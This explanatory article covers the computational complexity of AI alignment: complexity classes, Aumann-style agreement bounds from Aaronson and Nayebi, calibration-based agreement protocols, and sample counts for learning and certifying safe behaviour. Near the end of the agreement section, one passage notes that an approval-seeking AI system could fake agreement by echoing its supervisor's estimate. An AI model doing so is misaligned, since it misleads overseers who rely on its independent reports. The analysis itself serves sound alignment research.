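# The computational complexity of AI alignment and multi-agent coordination

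## What it means for a problem to be computationally hard

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how much time, memory, communication or data any method needs to solve a given problem. Researchers have applied it to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and to coordination among agents that plan or learn together. It appeals to them because a theorem about every possible method also covers methods that nobody has invented yet. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, wants to use the theory to determine when people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda, lists questions about when such supervision schemes reward good behaviour, when they are provably impossible, and how large their errors can get.

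### Fifty robots and three time slots

Suppose a warehouse has 50 robots and each needs one of three time slots. Some pairs clash, meaning they would block each other if they moved in the same slot. The problem is to decide whether a timetable without clashes exists. Mathematicians call this graph colouring. Each robot is a dot, a line joins each clashing pair, and the dots must be coloured with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour.

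One warehouse with its list of clashes is an *instance*. The *problem* is the infinite set of all such instances, with any number of robots and any pattern of clashes. The number of robots, n, is the *size* of an instance. Complexity theorists study the set because any single instance can be solved quickly by a program that prints the stored answer. They ask how the work grows with n.

The obvious method is to try all 3^50 assignments. That is about 7 × 10^23, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 23 million years. Each extra robot triples the time. Checking a finished timetable is much faster, because 50 robots make only 1,225 pairs. With 100 robots, there are 4,950 pairs to check but more than 5 × 10^47 possible assignments.

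The check grows polynomially (roughly n²/2) and the search exponentially (3^n). Aaronson (2011) explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that theorists count an algorithm as efficient if some polynomial in n bounds its running time from above, and as inefficient if an exponential bounds it from below. He acknowledges that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would be much faster in practice than one taking n^10000, and that some growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential. The convention has survived because polynomial-time algorithms have so often turned out to be fast in practice. It is also useful because a polynomial-time program that calls a polynomial-time subroutine still runs in polynomial time.

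The robot problem is easy with two slots instead of three. An algorithm can put any robot in the first slot, every robot that clashes with it in the second, every robot that clashes with those in the first, and so on, then repeat this for any robots not yet reached. If two clashing robots end up in the same slot, no assignment works; otherwise, the algorithm has found one that does. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for three slots, and the evidence that none exists comes from reductions.

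A *reduction* quickly translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, scheduling the robots reduces to satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of on/off switches meets every condition on a list. Each of the 50 robots gets three switches, one per slot, which makes 150. Each robot also gets one condition, that at least one of its switches is on. Each clashing pair adds three conditions, one per slot, that the two robots' switches for that slot are not both on. With 200 clashing pairs, there are 650 conditions in total, and any setting that meets them all gives a timetable (a robot with two switches on may take either slot). A fast method for SAT would therefore schedule the robots fast, so SAT is at least as hard as scheduling.

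This translation goes from colouring into SAT, so it is no evidence that the robots are hard to schedule. Showing that requires a translation from SAT into colouring. One exists, and it uses small patterns of dots and lines to represent the switches and conditions.

### The complexity classes

Theorists classify problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether two whole numbers share a factor greater than 1. Euclid's algorithm does this with at most about five divisions per decimal digit, according to the bound in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*.

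NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that anyone can check in polynomial time. Three-slot scheduling is in NP because the timetable serves as a certificate. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. SAT and three-slot scheduling are both NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for either would yield one for every problem in NP.

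In coNP problems, the "no" answers have short certificates. "Is it impossible to schedule these robots?" is a coNP problem because a single working timetable shows that the answer is no. If the answer is yes, no known kind of short proof works in every case. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates this asymmetry with a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found the trip, 855,597 units long, in March 2003, and anyone with the data could check its length by adding up the distances. Proving that no shorter trip existed took until May 2004 and used about 85 years of processor time.

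PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. In one such problem, two players take turns setting the true-or-false variables of a SAT instance, and the computer must decide whether the first player can guarantee that every condition holds at the end, whatever the second does. Polynomial memory is enough because the computer can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for each. Lecture slides from the University of Virginia list this problem, formally stated with quantified Boolean formulas, as PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest in the class.

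EXP allows exponential time, and the usual example is deciding whether White has a winning strategy from a given chess position on an n × n board. The hardness result assumes that no rule cuts long games short. NEXP allows exponential time just to check a proposed solution. The robot timetable problem becomes an example if the list of clashes is replaced by a short program that takes two serial numbers and outputs whether those robots clash. If the serial numbers have 100 binary digits, a page of code can describe a warehouse of about 10^30 robots, and their timetable would be far too long to write down. Size means the length of the description, so a problem can be very hard when a short description describes a huge object.

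PPAD is a different sort of class because its problems involve finding an object that always exists. The standard example is a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies, possibly randomised, from which no player gains by deviating alone. John Nash proved that every finite game has one, but his proof gives no fast way to find it. Every PPAD problem can be recast as a search in an enormous network of separate paths and loops, where a program computes the neighbours of any point. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, whether of that path or a different one. Following the given path always leads to one, but the path may be exponentially long.

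In the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP, each class contains the one before it. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP by showing that an exponential-time machine can simulate any polynomial-time machine on a suitable input and then output the opposite answer. The hardest problems in EXP and NEXP therefore have no polynomial-time algorithm. The result also means that at least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXP is a strict increase, but nobody has proved which. Most theorists expect that all three are, that NP differs from coNP, and that no fast algorithm solves every PPAD problem. If P equalled NP, every PPAD problem would also have a polynomial-time algorithm.

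### Undecidable problems and oracles

Some problems are outside all these classes because no algorithm can solve them in any amount of time. Alan Turing's example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If some program H always answered this correctly, we could write a second program D that takes a program's text and uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. D would loop forever if the answer is yes and stop if the answer is no. When run on its own text, D would therefore stop exactly if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

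*Undecidability* of this kind depends on having no time limit. It is possible to decide whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that long. Aaronson describes how Kurt Gödel applied the same idea to mathematical proof in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Although it is undecidable in general whether a statement has a proof, a computer can decide whether it has one of at most n symbols by trying every string up to that length. For n = 1000, however, there are about 2^1000 strings to try. Adding a bound to an undecidable problem can therefore make it solvable in principle but still infeasible in practice.

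An *oracle* is a source of answers that an algorithm can query but cannot inspect. In alignment theory, the oracle is usually human judgement. For example, if no rule defines a clash between two robots, a supervisor has to watch each pair and decide. An algorithm can ask her about a pair and use her answer, but it cannot examine how she reached it.

A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle. The proof that P differs from EXP relativizes, because simulating a machine and then reversing its answer works just as well when the machine consults an oracle. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them differ, so no argument that relativizes can settle whether P equals NP. This matters for alignment because a relativizing proof about supervision still holds when the oracle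 is human judgement. A proof that does algebra on the individual steps of a computation may not, since nobody can write human judgement out as such steps.

### Messages, examples and questions to a human

Besides time and memory, a problem's difficulty can be measured by its *communication complexity*, the number of bits or messages that parties must exchange to solve it, whatever their computing power. Suppose two warehouse controllers each hold a timetable for the 50 robots and want to know whether the two are identical. There are 3^50 possible timetables, so a method that is never wrong needs at least 80 bits in the worst case. If the controllers share a source of random numbers and accept a small chance of error, 20 bits of random checksums are enough, and two different timetables will pass as identical about once in a million tries.

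*Sample complexity* is the number of examples or interactions that a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. *Query complexity* counts the questions put to an oracle, here the human supervisor. A learner that chooses its questions can map every clash among the robots with 1,225 of them. A learner that only receives random pairs with her verdicts attached will keep meeting pairs it has already seen, and needs about 9,400 on average before it has met them all. (One that tolerates a small error rate needs fewer, and the theory of "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning works out how many.)

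The number of questions a problem requires is separate from the amount of computation it requires. After the supervisor has answered all 1,225 questions, the computer still has 3^50 possible assignments to search. Even an infinitely fast computer would have to question her. For example, a timetable that splits the robots 17, 17 and 16 puts 392 pairs in shared slots, and confirming that it has no clashes takes 392 questions, because any pair the computer skipped might clash.

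The example also shows the difference between computing with a known model and learning an unknown one. Scheduling is pure computation if the robots have the clash list, but otherwise they have to discover the clashes by asking or by colliding. Garrido-Merchán (2026) writes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the most common source of confusion in multi-agent theory is that a reduction valid for computing with a known model may be unusable for learning. In his example, each agent in a team sees only part of the situation. One can rewrite the team's problem exactly as a single-agent problem, but only by using the probabilities that govern how the world changes and what each agent observes, which a learner does not have. An easy planning problem may therefore be hard to learn, but a problem that is hard with a known model is always hard to learn as well, because anyone who knew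 the model could turn a fast learner into a fast planner by simulating the world for it.

### Worst case, average case and approximation

A method's *worst-case* time at size n is the longest it takes on any instance of that size. Most hardness theorems are about worst-case time, so they don't rule out a method that is fast on nearly all instances.

*Average-case* complexity measures how hard a problem is on typical instances drawn from a given probability distribution. If each pair of robots clashes with probability one half, the 50 robots contain on average about 3,600 groups of four that all clash with one another. One such group rules out a three-slot timetable, and a computer can quickly check all 230,300 groups of four. The problem is therefore easy under that distribution, and the answer is almost always no. However, this result is useful only to the extent that the distribution matches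 the instances that actually arise. Worst-case complexity matters again when an opponent chooses the instances, as in debate, where two AI systems argue before a weaker judge.

*Approximation* means accepting a solution that is guaranteed to be within a certain distance of the optimum. If the robots are placed one at a time, each in the slot where it clashes least with those already there, at most a third of the clashing pairs end up together, or 66 out of 200. This takes almost no computation. Some problems are hard even to approximate. One is finding the smallest number of slots that avoids every clash. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an answer within a factor of n^0.99 of that minimum, where n is the number of robots. For large n, such a guarantee is hardly better than giving every robot its own slot.

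### Four questions to put to a theorem

A hardness theorem applies to a specific formal problem, and variants of that problem may be easy. For example, deciding whether robots can be scheduled in three time slots without clashes is NP-complete, but the problem is easy with two slots, or if a third of the clashing pairs may share a slot. When a theorem uses words like "aligned" or "safe", most of the argument will be about whether the formal problem captures what they mean.

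A problem's hardness depends on which instances it includes. The reduction from SAT requires that any pattern of clashes be allowed. If each robot instead occupies one stretch of a single long aisle, and two robots clash when their stretches overlap, then a timetable exists exactly when no point of the aisle lies in more than three stretches. One pass along the aisle is enough to check this.

Computational hardness results often depend on unproved assumptions. NP-hardness rules out a fast method only if P differs from NP, which was still an open question at the start of December 2026. Other results rely on stronger conjectures, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is now in serious doubt. ETH holds that 3-SAT, the version of SAT with three switches per condition, takes time exponential in the number of switches. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced algorithms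 that would refute it. Eurasia Review reports that an independent examination of the claims was still under way in November, but Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, already treats ETH as refuted. He lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95% because of the news, then raised it to 96% because of proofs from the same two companies of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP.

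If OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH is correct, every lower bound that assumes ETH loses its justification, but it does not follow that anyone can solve larger instances. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider took no position on whether the proof is right. He used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate when its algorithm begins to do better than exhaustive search. He found that the version that attains the headline bound does no better on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer.

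Each hardness result covers a particular class of methods. If P differs from NP, no deterministic algorithm, including a trained neural network, can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem correctly in polynomial time. (Extending this to randomised algorithms requires a slightly stronger assumption.) Lower bounds on queries are narrower, because they cover only methods that learn about the oracle solely by querying it. For example, if the supervisor reported a clash exactly when two robots used the same corridor, a method with access to that rule could read the 50 corridor labels instead of querying her.

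## How many messages people and AI systems need to reach agreement

Some researchers treat alignment as a communication problem. People and AI systems each know things the others don't, and they have to exchange messages until they judge outcomes in about the same way. The researchers measure how hard alignment is by the number of messages or bits this takes. Most of this work builds on a theorem that Robert Aumann, a mathematician and economist, proved in 1976.

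### Two parties with a common prior

Aumann's theorem is about Bayesians, who start with a probability for every possible state of the world (their *prior*) and update those probabilities as they observe evidence. Suppose two honest Bayesians have a *common prior*, meaning that they started with the same probabilities and differ only in what they have observed since. Suppose also that their current estimates are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann proved that the two estimates must then be equal, even if neither Bayesian knows what evidence the other has.

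For example, suppose a warehouse robot stops with a fault code from 1 to 9. All nine codes are equally likely, and codes 3 and 4 mean that the battery is about to catch fire. An AI system has a sensor that shows whether the code is 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. The supervisor's sensor shows whether it is 1–4, 5–8 or 9. The actual code is 1.

The system announces a fire risk of 1/3. The supervisor's range contains four codes, two of them dangerous, so she announces 1/2. This implies that the code is at most 4, which the system already knew, so it announces 1/3 again. From the repeated 1/3, the supervisor can rule out 4, because the system would now be certain of a fire if the code were 4. She lowers her estimate to 1/3. They agree after three messages, without either describing a sensor reading.

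Aaronson proved a limit on the length of such conversations in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005). If two parties with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, they will agree to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 messages. The limit doesn't depend on the number of possible states, so it is the same for nine fault codes as for 2^10000. Aaronson had suspected that the conversations might be absurdly long, which would have explained why honest and rational people still disagree.

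The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over all states, weighted by the prior. In the robot example, this average is 2/27 for the system's first estimate, 3/27 for the supervisor's reply and 4/27 for the system's second estimate. Each message raises the average by exactly the average squared difference between the two parties' estimates. As long as the estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, that increase is more than δε². The average cannot exceed 1 because the estimates cannot, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

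An exact estimate might take infinitely many bits to write down, but Aaronson showed that two bits per message are enough. Both parties work out the estimate that an outsider would make after hearing only the conversation so far. Each then says whether its own estimate is well above that figure, well below it or close to it. The number of messages is still on the order of 1/(δε²), although the constant in his proof is 3,072.

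Aaronson found cases where repeated announcements need almost 1/ε² messages, but a protocol that deliberately adds noise needs only two in those cases. The best lower bound he could prove for all protocols was only about log(1/ε) bits. In his example, two parties each hold a private number and want to estimate the sum, so each has to tell the other its number to within about ε. With ε = 0.01, that takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

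1 − δ is the probability of agreement under the parties' shared prior, so they may fail to agree if the true state is one they both considered extremely unlikely.

### Many objectives and no common prior

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) extends Aaronson's analysis to alignment. Nayebi considers N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives such as helpfulness, honesty and privacy. Each objective has up to D possible states. For a chatbot, a state might be a prompt together with its context and the tools the system used. Each objective assigns every state a score between 0 and 1.

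The agents need not have a common prior. Nayebi measures how far apart their priors are by the *prior distance* ν. For two agents with one prior each, ν is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each state. If one agent thinks that two states are equally likely and the other gives them probabilities of 75% and 25%, then ν = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. A common prior exists exactly when ν is 0.

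The agents agree if, for every objective and every pair of agents, the pair's expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. Until then, they broadcast numbers between 0 and 1, and each agent uses the numbers it receives to rule out states.

Nayebi also assumes that the agents are honest, perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. He chose these favourable conditions to prove lower bounds, since real agents should need at least as many messages to reach agreement as ideal ones. This holds only if the real task is as demanding as the formal one. A company may be satisfied with a system that is acceptable on the objectives that matter for a product, even if not every pair of agents agrees on every objective.

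### How the agents reach agreement

Nayebi proves that the agents agree after O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages, where O means "at most, up to a constant factor". His algorithm handles the objectives one at a time and has three steps.

1. **Ruling out states.** The agents pass their expected scores along a network that connects all of them. Nayebi argues that, as long as two agents disagree, someone must receive a surprising message within about N transmissions and can use it to rule out states.

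2. **Building a common prior.** After each round, the agents check whether some single prior would account for all their current beliefs. Each of the N agents can narrow down D states at most D − 1 times, and each narrowing takes about N messages. They therefore need at most about N²D messages before such a prior exists, because by then every agent would know the exact state.

3. **Agreeing.** The agents adopt that prior and apply Aaronson's result for groups. The large exponents come from this step. If the network is a ring, messages have to travel a long way, and the permitted failure probability δ has to be divided among roughly N² pairs of agents and M objectives.

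If M = 10, N = 2, D = 1,000,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, then, ignoring constants, finding a common prior for every objective takes up to 40 million messages, and the agreement step takes up to about 5 × 10^11. Nayebi uses Aaronson's group bound with δ² in the denominator, whereas Aaronson states it with δ. Both are valid upper bounds, but Aaronson's version would reduce the agreement term to M²N⁵/(ε²δ), or 640 million messages.

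The step that rules out states has a more serious problem. Suppose two agents have no private evidence about whether a reply is harmful. One began with a probability of 0.9 that it is harmless and the other with 0.5. Each would announce its starting probability whether or not the reply was harmful, so neither announcement rules out any states. They will keep disagreeing until somebody brings in new evidence. Nayebi's argument that disagreement produces a surprise works when the agents have a common prior, but it is hard to see how it covers this case. The upper bound is therefore more reliable for agents whose combined evidence would settle the question than for agents whose priors conflict. If this objection is right, agreement is harder than the upper bound suggests, and sometimes impossible by conversation alone.

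### The least that agreement can cost

Nayebi's general lower bound is Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits, where Ω means "at least, up to a constant factor". This is a worst-case bound, meaning that for some objectives and priors, no protocol can use fewer bits. With M = 10 objectives, N = 2 agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 10 × 4 × 6.6, or about 270 bits. A person answering one yes-or-no question every ten seconds could supply that many in 45 minutes.

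The factor log(1/ε) is again the number of bits needed to state a number to a given precision, and M appears because each objective has its own number. The factor N² is harder to justify. An earlier version of Nayebi (2025) obtains it by adding log(1/ε) bits for every pair of agents. This counts a message once for each pair it helps, even though an agent can announce its private number to everybody at once. In the proof's example, announcing suitably rounded numbers takes only about N log(N/ε) bits. For 100 agents and ε = 0.01, that is about 1,300 bits, compared with 66,000 from the formula with N². The proof therefore doesn't establish that the number of bits must grow with the square of the number of agents. For two agents, the difference is only a constant factor.

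Nayebi considers the number of objectives the more serious obstacle, partly because AI systems may need to agree only with people, not with one another.

He proves higher bounds for protocols that meet extra conditions. In a *smooth* protocol, the agents' beliefs must be no further apart at the end than at the start, though the formal condition is somewhat stricter. The bound for smooth protocols is Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))). The ν term adds little because ν is at most 1 in the theorem, so when ε is one half or less, it at most doubles the bound, and Ω ignores constant factors.

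The highest bound is Ω(MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)]). With a million states and ν = 0.5, it comes to about 20 million bits. The person answering a question every ten seconds would need about 19 years of eight-hour days. A computer could send those 2.5 megabytes almost instantly.

This bound applies only if several conditions hold:

- No single bit may change the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor. The announcement that ruled out fault code 4 breaks this rule, because it made one state impossible. (Nayebi shows that a protocol with "high", "medium" and "low" messages can be adapted to satisfy it at a small extra cost.)
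- The agents must first construct a common prior, by making their beliefs satisfy a set of equations due to the economists Ziv Hellman and Dov Samet. The equations concern the ratios between the agents' probabilities for different states.
- The agents' initial knowledge must connect every pair of states by exactly one chain, so that no link is redundant.

A protocol that reaches agreement in another way might avoid the factor D, and nothing in the general lower bound rules this out.

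The table compares the bounds for M = 10, N = 2, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05, D = 1,000,000 and ν = 0.5, again ignoring constants.

| Setting | Bound | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, one objective, common prior (Aaronson) | At most 1/(δε²) messages | 200,000 messages |
| No common prior, upper bound (Nayebi) | O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)) messages | 5 × 10^11 messages |
| Every protocol, lower bound (Nayebi) | Ω(MN² log(1/ε)) bits | 270 bits |
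| Smooth protocols, lower bound (Nayebi) | Ω(MN²(ν + log(1/ε))) bits | 290 bits |
| Most restricted protocols, lower bound (Nayebi) | Ω(MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)]) bits | 20 million bits |

### Are there too many human values to communicate?

Nayebi concludes from the general lower bound that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". The bound alone doesn't support this conclusion, because it grows only linearly with M, the number of objectives. With two agents and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 27 bits per objective, so a million objectives would require about 27 million bits, or slightly more than three megabytes.

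The amount of communication needed is exponential only if the number of objectives is. Nayebi acknowledges this, and his example has about as many objectives as there are states. In a June 2026 talk, he again illustrated the claim with one objective per state. If it takes 100 bits to describe a state, there are about 10^30 states, and a separate objective for each would be too many to communicate.

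However, he doesn't prove that human values are like this, and there is a good reason to doubt it. A person's values are somehow represented in her brain, so a description of her values need not be longer than a description of her brain. She can judge an enormous number of situations but can't store an unrelated verdict for each, so her verdicts must follow from something much shorter than a list of them.

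The lower bound doesn't allow for such connections, because it concerns the worst case, in which learning one objective reveals nothing about the others. Suppose instead that a thousand rules all follow from ten principles. Agents with unlimited computing power could agree on the principles and derive the rules, at a cost closer to that of ten objectives than of a thousand. (Agents with limited computing power might find the derivation hard, but that is a cost in computation.)

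Nayebi's practical advice still holds despite this criticism. He recommends choosing a small set of objectives for each use, or a few that nearly everyone accepts, such as corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. A shorter list requires less communication under any of these bounds, though the reduction is only proportional to the cut in the list unless the full list really is exponentially long.

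One reader of the work objected that AI systems already get most of the necessary bits from *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. If human values can be worked out from that text, however complicated they are, people only have to tell the model which of the things it has learned to use. Ten bits are enough to pick one candidate out of 1,024. Nayebi replied that these bits are an index into a large set of hypotheses, and that somebody still has to resolve the same ambiguity during pretraining. In his view, the lower bound applies at whatever stage the bits are supplied.

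He is right that the information has to come from somewhere, but the objection was about how hard that information is to obtain, and on that point it is strong. A collection of 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), at about 17 bits each, contains around 5 × 10^14 bits, or 25 million times the 20 million bits in the most restricted example. Most of those bits have nothing to do with values, and people wrote the text for other reasons, so it may fit several incompatible accounts of what they want. The bounds don't show whether the text singles out the right one.

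### Agents with limited computing power

All these counts leave out the computation agents do between messages. Nayebi also considers agents that can only estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. Before an agent sends a message, it draws possible states at random and works out what the other agents would have said in each. Simulating their reasoning takes further samples, and so on back through the conversation. If each level takes B samples, a conversation of T messages takes about B^T samples.

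He gives an example with two agents, one objective, a common prior and the loose tolerances ε = δ = 1/2. The bound on the number of sampling and scoring operations is about 10^(10^13.28), which has roughly 19 trillion digits. With the same tolerances, Aaronson's theorem guarantees that two agents with unlimited computing power will agree within eight messages.

The huge number is an upper bound for one protocol, so it doesn't show that agreement requires that much. Most of it comes from an additional requirement, which Nayebi adapts from Aaronson. An observer with unlimited computing power, who sees the conversation and everything the agents know, must be almost unable to distinguish them from perfect Bayesians. Aaronson introduced a requirement of this kind because, without one, two agents could agree trivially by ignoring their evidence and both answering 1/2 before either sent a message.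 His own simulation takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). He called it impractical and expected that others could considerably improve both the procedure and the analysis.

Nayebi proves a lower bound for this family of sampling protocols. The bound depends on rare states that random samples are likely to miss, and it doesn't cover agents that reach agreement by other means.

### Calibration instead of perfect rationality

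*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires less of the participants than perfectly imitating a Bayesian. In its main example, a doctor and a machine-learning model predict outcomes for a series of patients. The model has learned from far more cases, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, they take turns announcing predictions until they agree to within ε, and then both learn the outcome.

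*Conversation calibration* replaces the assumptions of rationality and a common prior. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 60% of the days for which she forecasts a 60% chance of rain. Conversation calibration applies this test to each round of the conversation and each combination of the two latest predictions. If the doctor says 40% and the model replies 60%, 60% of the patients for whom this happens should turn out to have the disease. The doctor has to meet the same standard in her replies. A Bayesian with a correct prior meets it automatically, and many non-Bayesian forecasters can meet it too.

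If both parties are calibrated in this sense and there are enough patients, the parties will agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds in all but a fraction δ of cases. This matches Aaronson's bound, although he assumed much more about the parties. Their final predictions also have a lower average squared error than either party's first predictions. The reasoning is similar to Aaronson's. Each round in which they still disagree lowers the average squared error by a substantial amount, and it can't fall below zero.

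People don't usually give their views as exact probabilities, so in another version each party only names the action it would take, such as a treatment or a diagnostic test. The parties agree when each regards the other's choice as within ε of the best. Reaching agreement takes at most 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 for ε = δ = 0.1, compared with 1,000 for numerical predictions. This limit doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes, although the number of cases needed for calibration does.

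Collina and colleagues give a computationally efficient method that turns any predictive model into one that approximately satisfies the calibration condition, whoever it talks to. With more than two parties, one can act as a hub. The hub has to be calibrated with respect to every other party, but the others only have to be calibrated with respect to the hub. The number of times each party speaks doesn't grow with the size of the group.

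These results avoid both the factor D and the enormous amount of computation needed for simulation in Nayebi's analysis. They don't contradict his lower bounds, because the parties never construct a common prior and don't have to be indistinguishable from perfect Bayesians. Instead, the parties need a long series of cases with outcomes that both can observe. A hospital, for example, can find out whether a patient had the disease. But for many questions about values, such as whether an assistant was right to put a user's privacy ahead of a relative's worry, no observable outcome shows which party's judgement was better calibrated.

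### Whether agreement is alignment

In Nayebi's model, all the agents use the same scoring function for each objective. They may disagree about which state they are in, but if they all knew the state, they would give it the same score. A disagreement about privacy, for example, can therefore only be about facts or probabilities. The model doesn't cover two people who know all the facts and still rank privacy differently, because they have different scoring functions.

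One can extend the definition of a state to include which scoring function is correct. The two people would then be uncertain about a moral fact, and each would treat the other's opinion as evidence about it. Aaronson makes a related point about Aumann's theorem, that a common prior would include common probabilities for every way of reading an ambiguous sentence or weighing a piece of evidence. But most of the difficulty then lies in assuming a common prior, because people with different moral outlooks may well start with different probabilities. They would then be like the two agents who started at 0.9 and 0.5 and had no evidence to exchange.

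Parties can also agree on a poor estimate. Suppose two fair coins are flipped. An AI system sees one, its supervisor sees the other, and they want to know whether the coins match. Whatever each sees, it estimates the probability of a match as 1/2. They agree immediately and stop talking, although either could have settled the question for the other by describing its coin. Requiring calibrated estimates wouldn't help, because an estimate of 1/2 is perfectly calibrated here. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the question of when the agreed estimate is approximately correct as an open problem.

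*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that when somebody has to act on what the parties agree, the value of agreement decays exponentially with the communication complexity of the problem. In the coin example, suppose there are ten pairs of coins and a prize for correctly saying which pairs match. The parties can agree at once on an arbitrary guess, which wins with probability 1/1,024. If one of them sent ten bits describing its coins, the other would be certain to win. The paper also shows that an agreement protocol can exchange arbitrarily many bits on problems that need very little communication, so a long conversation isn't evidence that the problem was hard.

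Aaronson's and Nayebi's protocols depend on each party reporting what it actually expects. A system trained to win approval could reach apparent agreement in one message by repeating the supervisor's number. In the setting of Collina and colleagues, comparing predictions with outcomes would eventually reveal this, because the copied predictions would be calibrated only if the supervisor's were. Without outcomes to check against, the conversation would look the same as if the system had reached her conclusion independently.

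## How many examples it takes to learn or certify safe behaviour

Comparing an AI system's predictions with what happens can show whether its judgement is good, but each comparison takes time or money, and the dangerous cases may be rare. Learning theory gives the number of examples a learner needs before it will probably behave safely, and the number of trials a tester needs before trusting the learner.

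### Learning a rule from examples

Suppose a warehouse robot has to learn which actions its supervisor considers safe. It starts with a finite set H of candidate rules, each of which labels every possible action safe or unsafe. One of the rules matches her judgement exactly. The robot sees m random actions with her verdicts and adopts any rule that fits them all. The PAC guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the adopted rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of actions from the same distribution.

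To find out how large m must be, call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of actions. A bad rule agrees with the supervisor on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees on all m with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in H, so the probability that any of them survives is less than |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

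m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

If it takes 100 bits to write down a rule, then |H| = 2^100 and ln|H| is about 69.3. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the robot needs about 7,200 examples for ε = 0.01 and 72 million for ε = 10^-6. Doubling the number of rules adds only 69 examples at ε = 0.01, but cutting the error rate to a tenth takes ten times as many examples.

For infinite sets of rules, the VC dimension replaces ln|H|, up to logarithmic factors. It is the largest number of actions that the rules can label in every possible way.

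The formula is of little use for large neural networks. A network with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2^(112 billion) settings, for which the formula gives 7.8 trillion examples at ε = 0.01. Networks often learn from far fewer, which is consistent with the theorem because the number it gives is always enough but may be more than necessary.

Finding the smallest number of examples needed can be computationally hard. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) study organisations, such as hospitals, that train a model together and want to collect as little data as possible. They prove that deciding whether m examples are enough is NP-hard, even for a single organisation that knows the distribution of its data and has a complete list of the rules.

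Their reduction is from set cover, the problem of deciding whether some m of the given sets together contain every element. Each set becomes an action and each element becomes a wrong rule, which errs on the actions whose sets contain that element. If the sets are {1,2}, {2,3} and {3,4}, examples of the first and third actions eliminate all four wrong rules, because those two sets cover all four elements. (The full construction also gives each wrong rule an action on which only it errs.)

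However, the examples are random, so a small cover helps only if the learner happens to draw it. With 20 possible actions and five draws, the chance of drawing a particular sequence is one in 3.2 million. The proof works only if the required confidence, 1 − δ, is about that low, although the paper prints this condition with the inequality reversed. At 95% confidence, a computer can estimate the answer by simulating the draws a few thousand times and counting how often a bad rule survives. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out checking whether a dataset is large enough at the confidence levels people use. In practice, the greater difficulty is that nobody has the full list of rules or knows the exact distribution.

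Procaccia and colleagues also give an efficient method for approximating the minimum number of examples. For a finite set of rules H, its answer is at most (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ln(1/δ) times the minimum. In a test with 50 versions of a handwriting-recognition model, its answer was 4.2 times the number of examples needed. The method needs a constraint for each pair of rules that differ too much, so it can't handle a list of 2^100 rules.

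### Testing a finished system

A tester who examines one finished system has one rule to check, rather than 2^100 to choose among. With |H| = 1, the formula becomes m ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε, or about 3/ε for 95% confidence. A direct calculation gives the same result. A system that fails each trial with probability p passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p.

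A system with a failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of passing 299 independent trials without a failure. Passing them all doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the system's failure rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on how reliable such systems usually are.

Certifying a very low failure rate takes many trials. If a company expects a billion uses and wants fewer than one failure on average, it has to show that the rate is below one in a billion, which takes about three billion trials. In general, such a test needs about three times as many trials as the deployment has uses.

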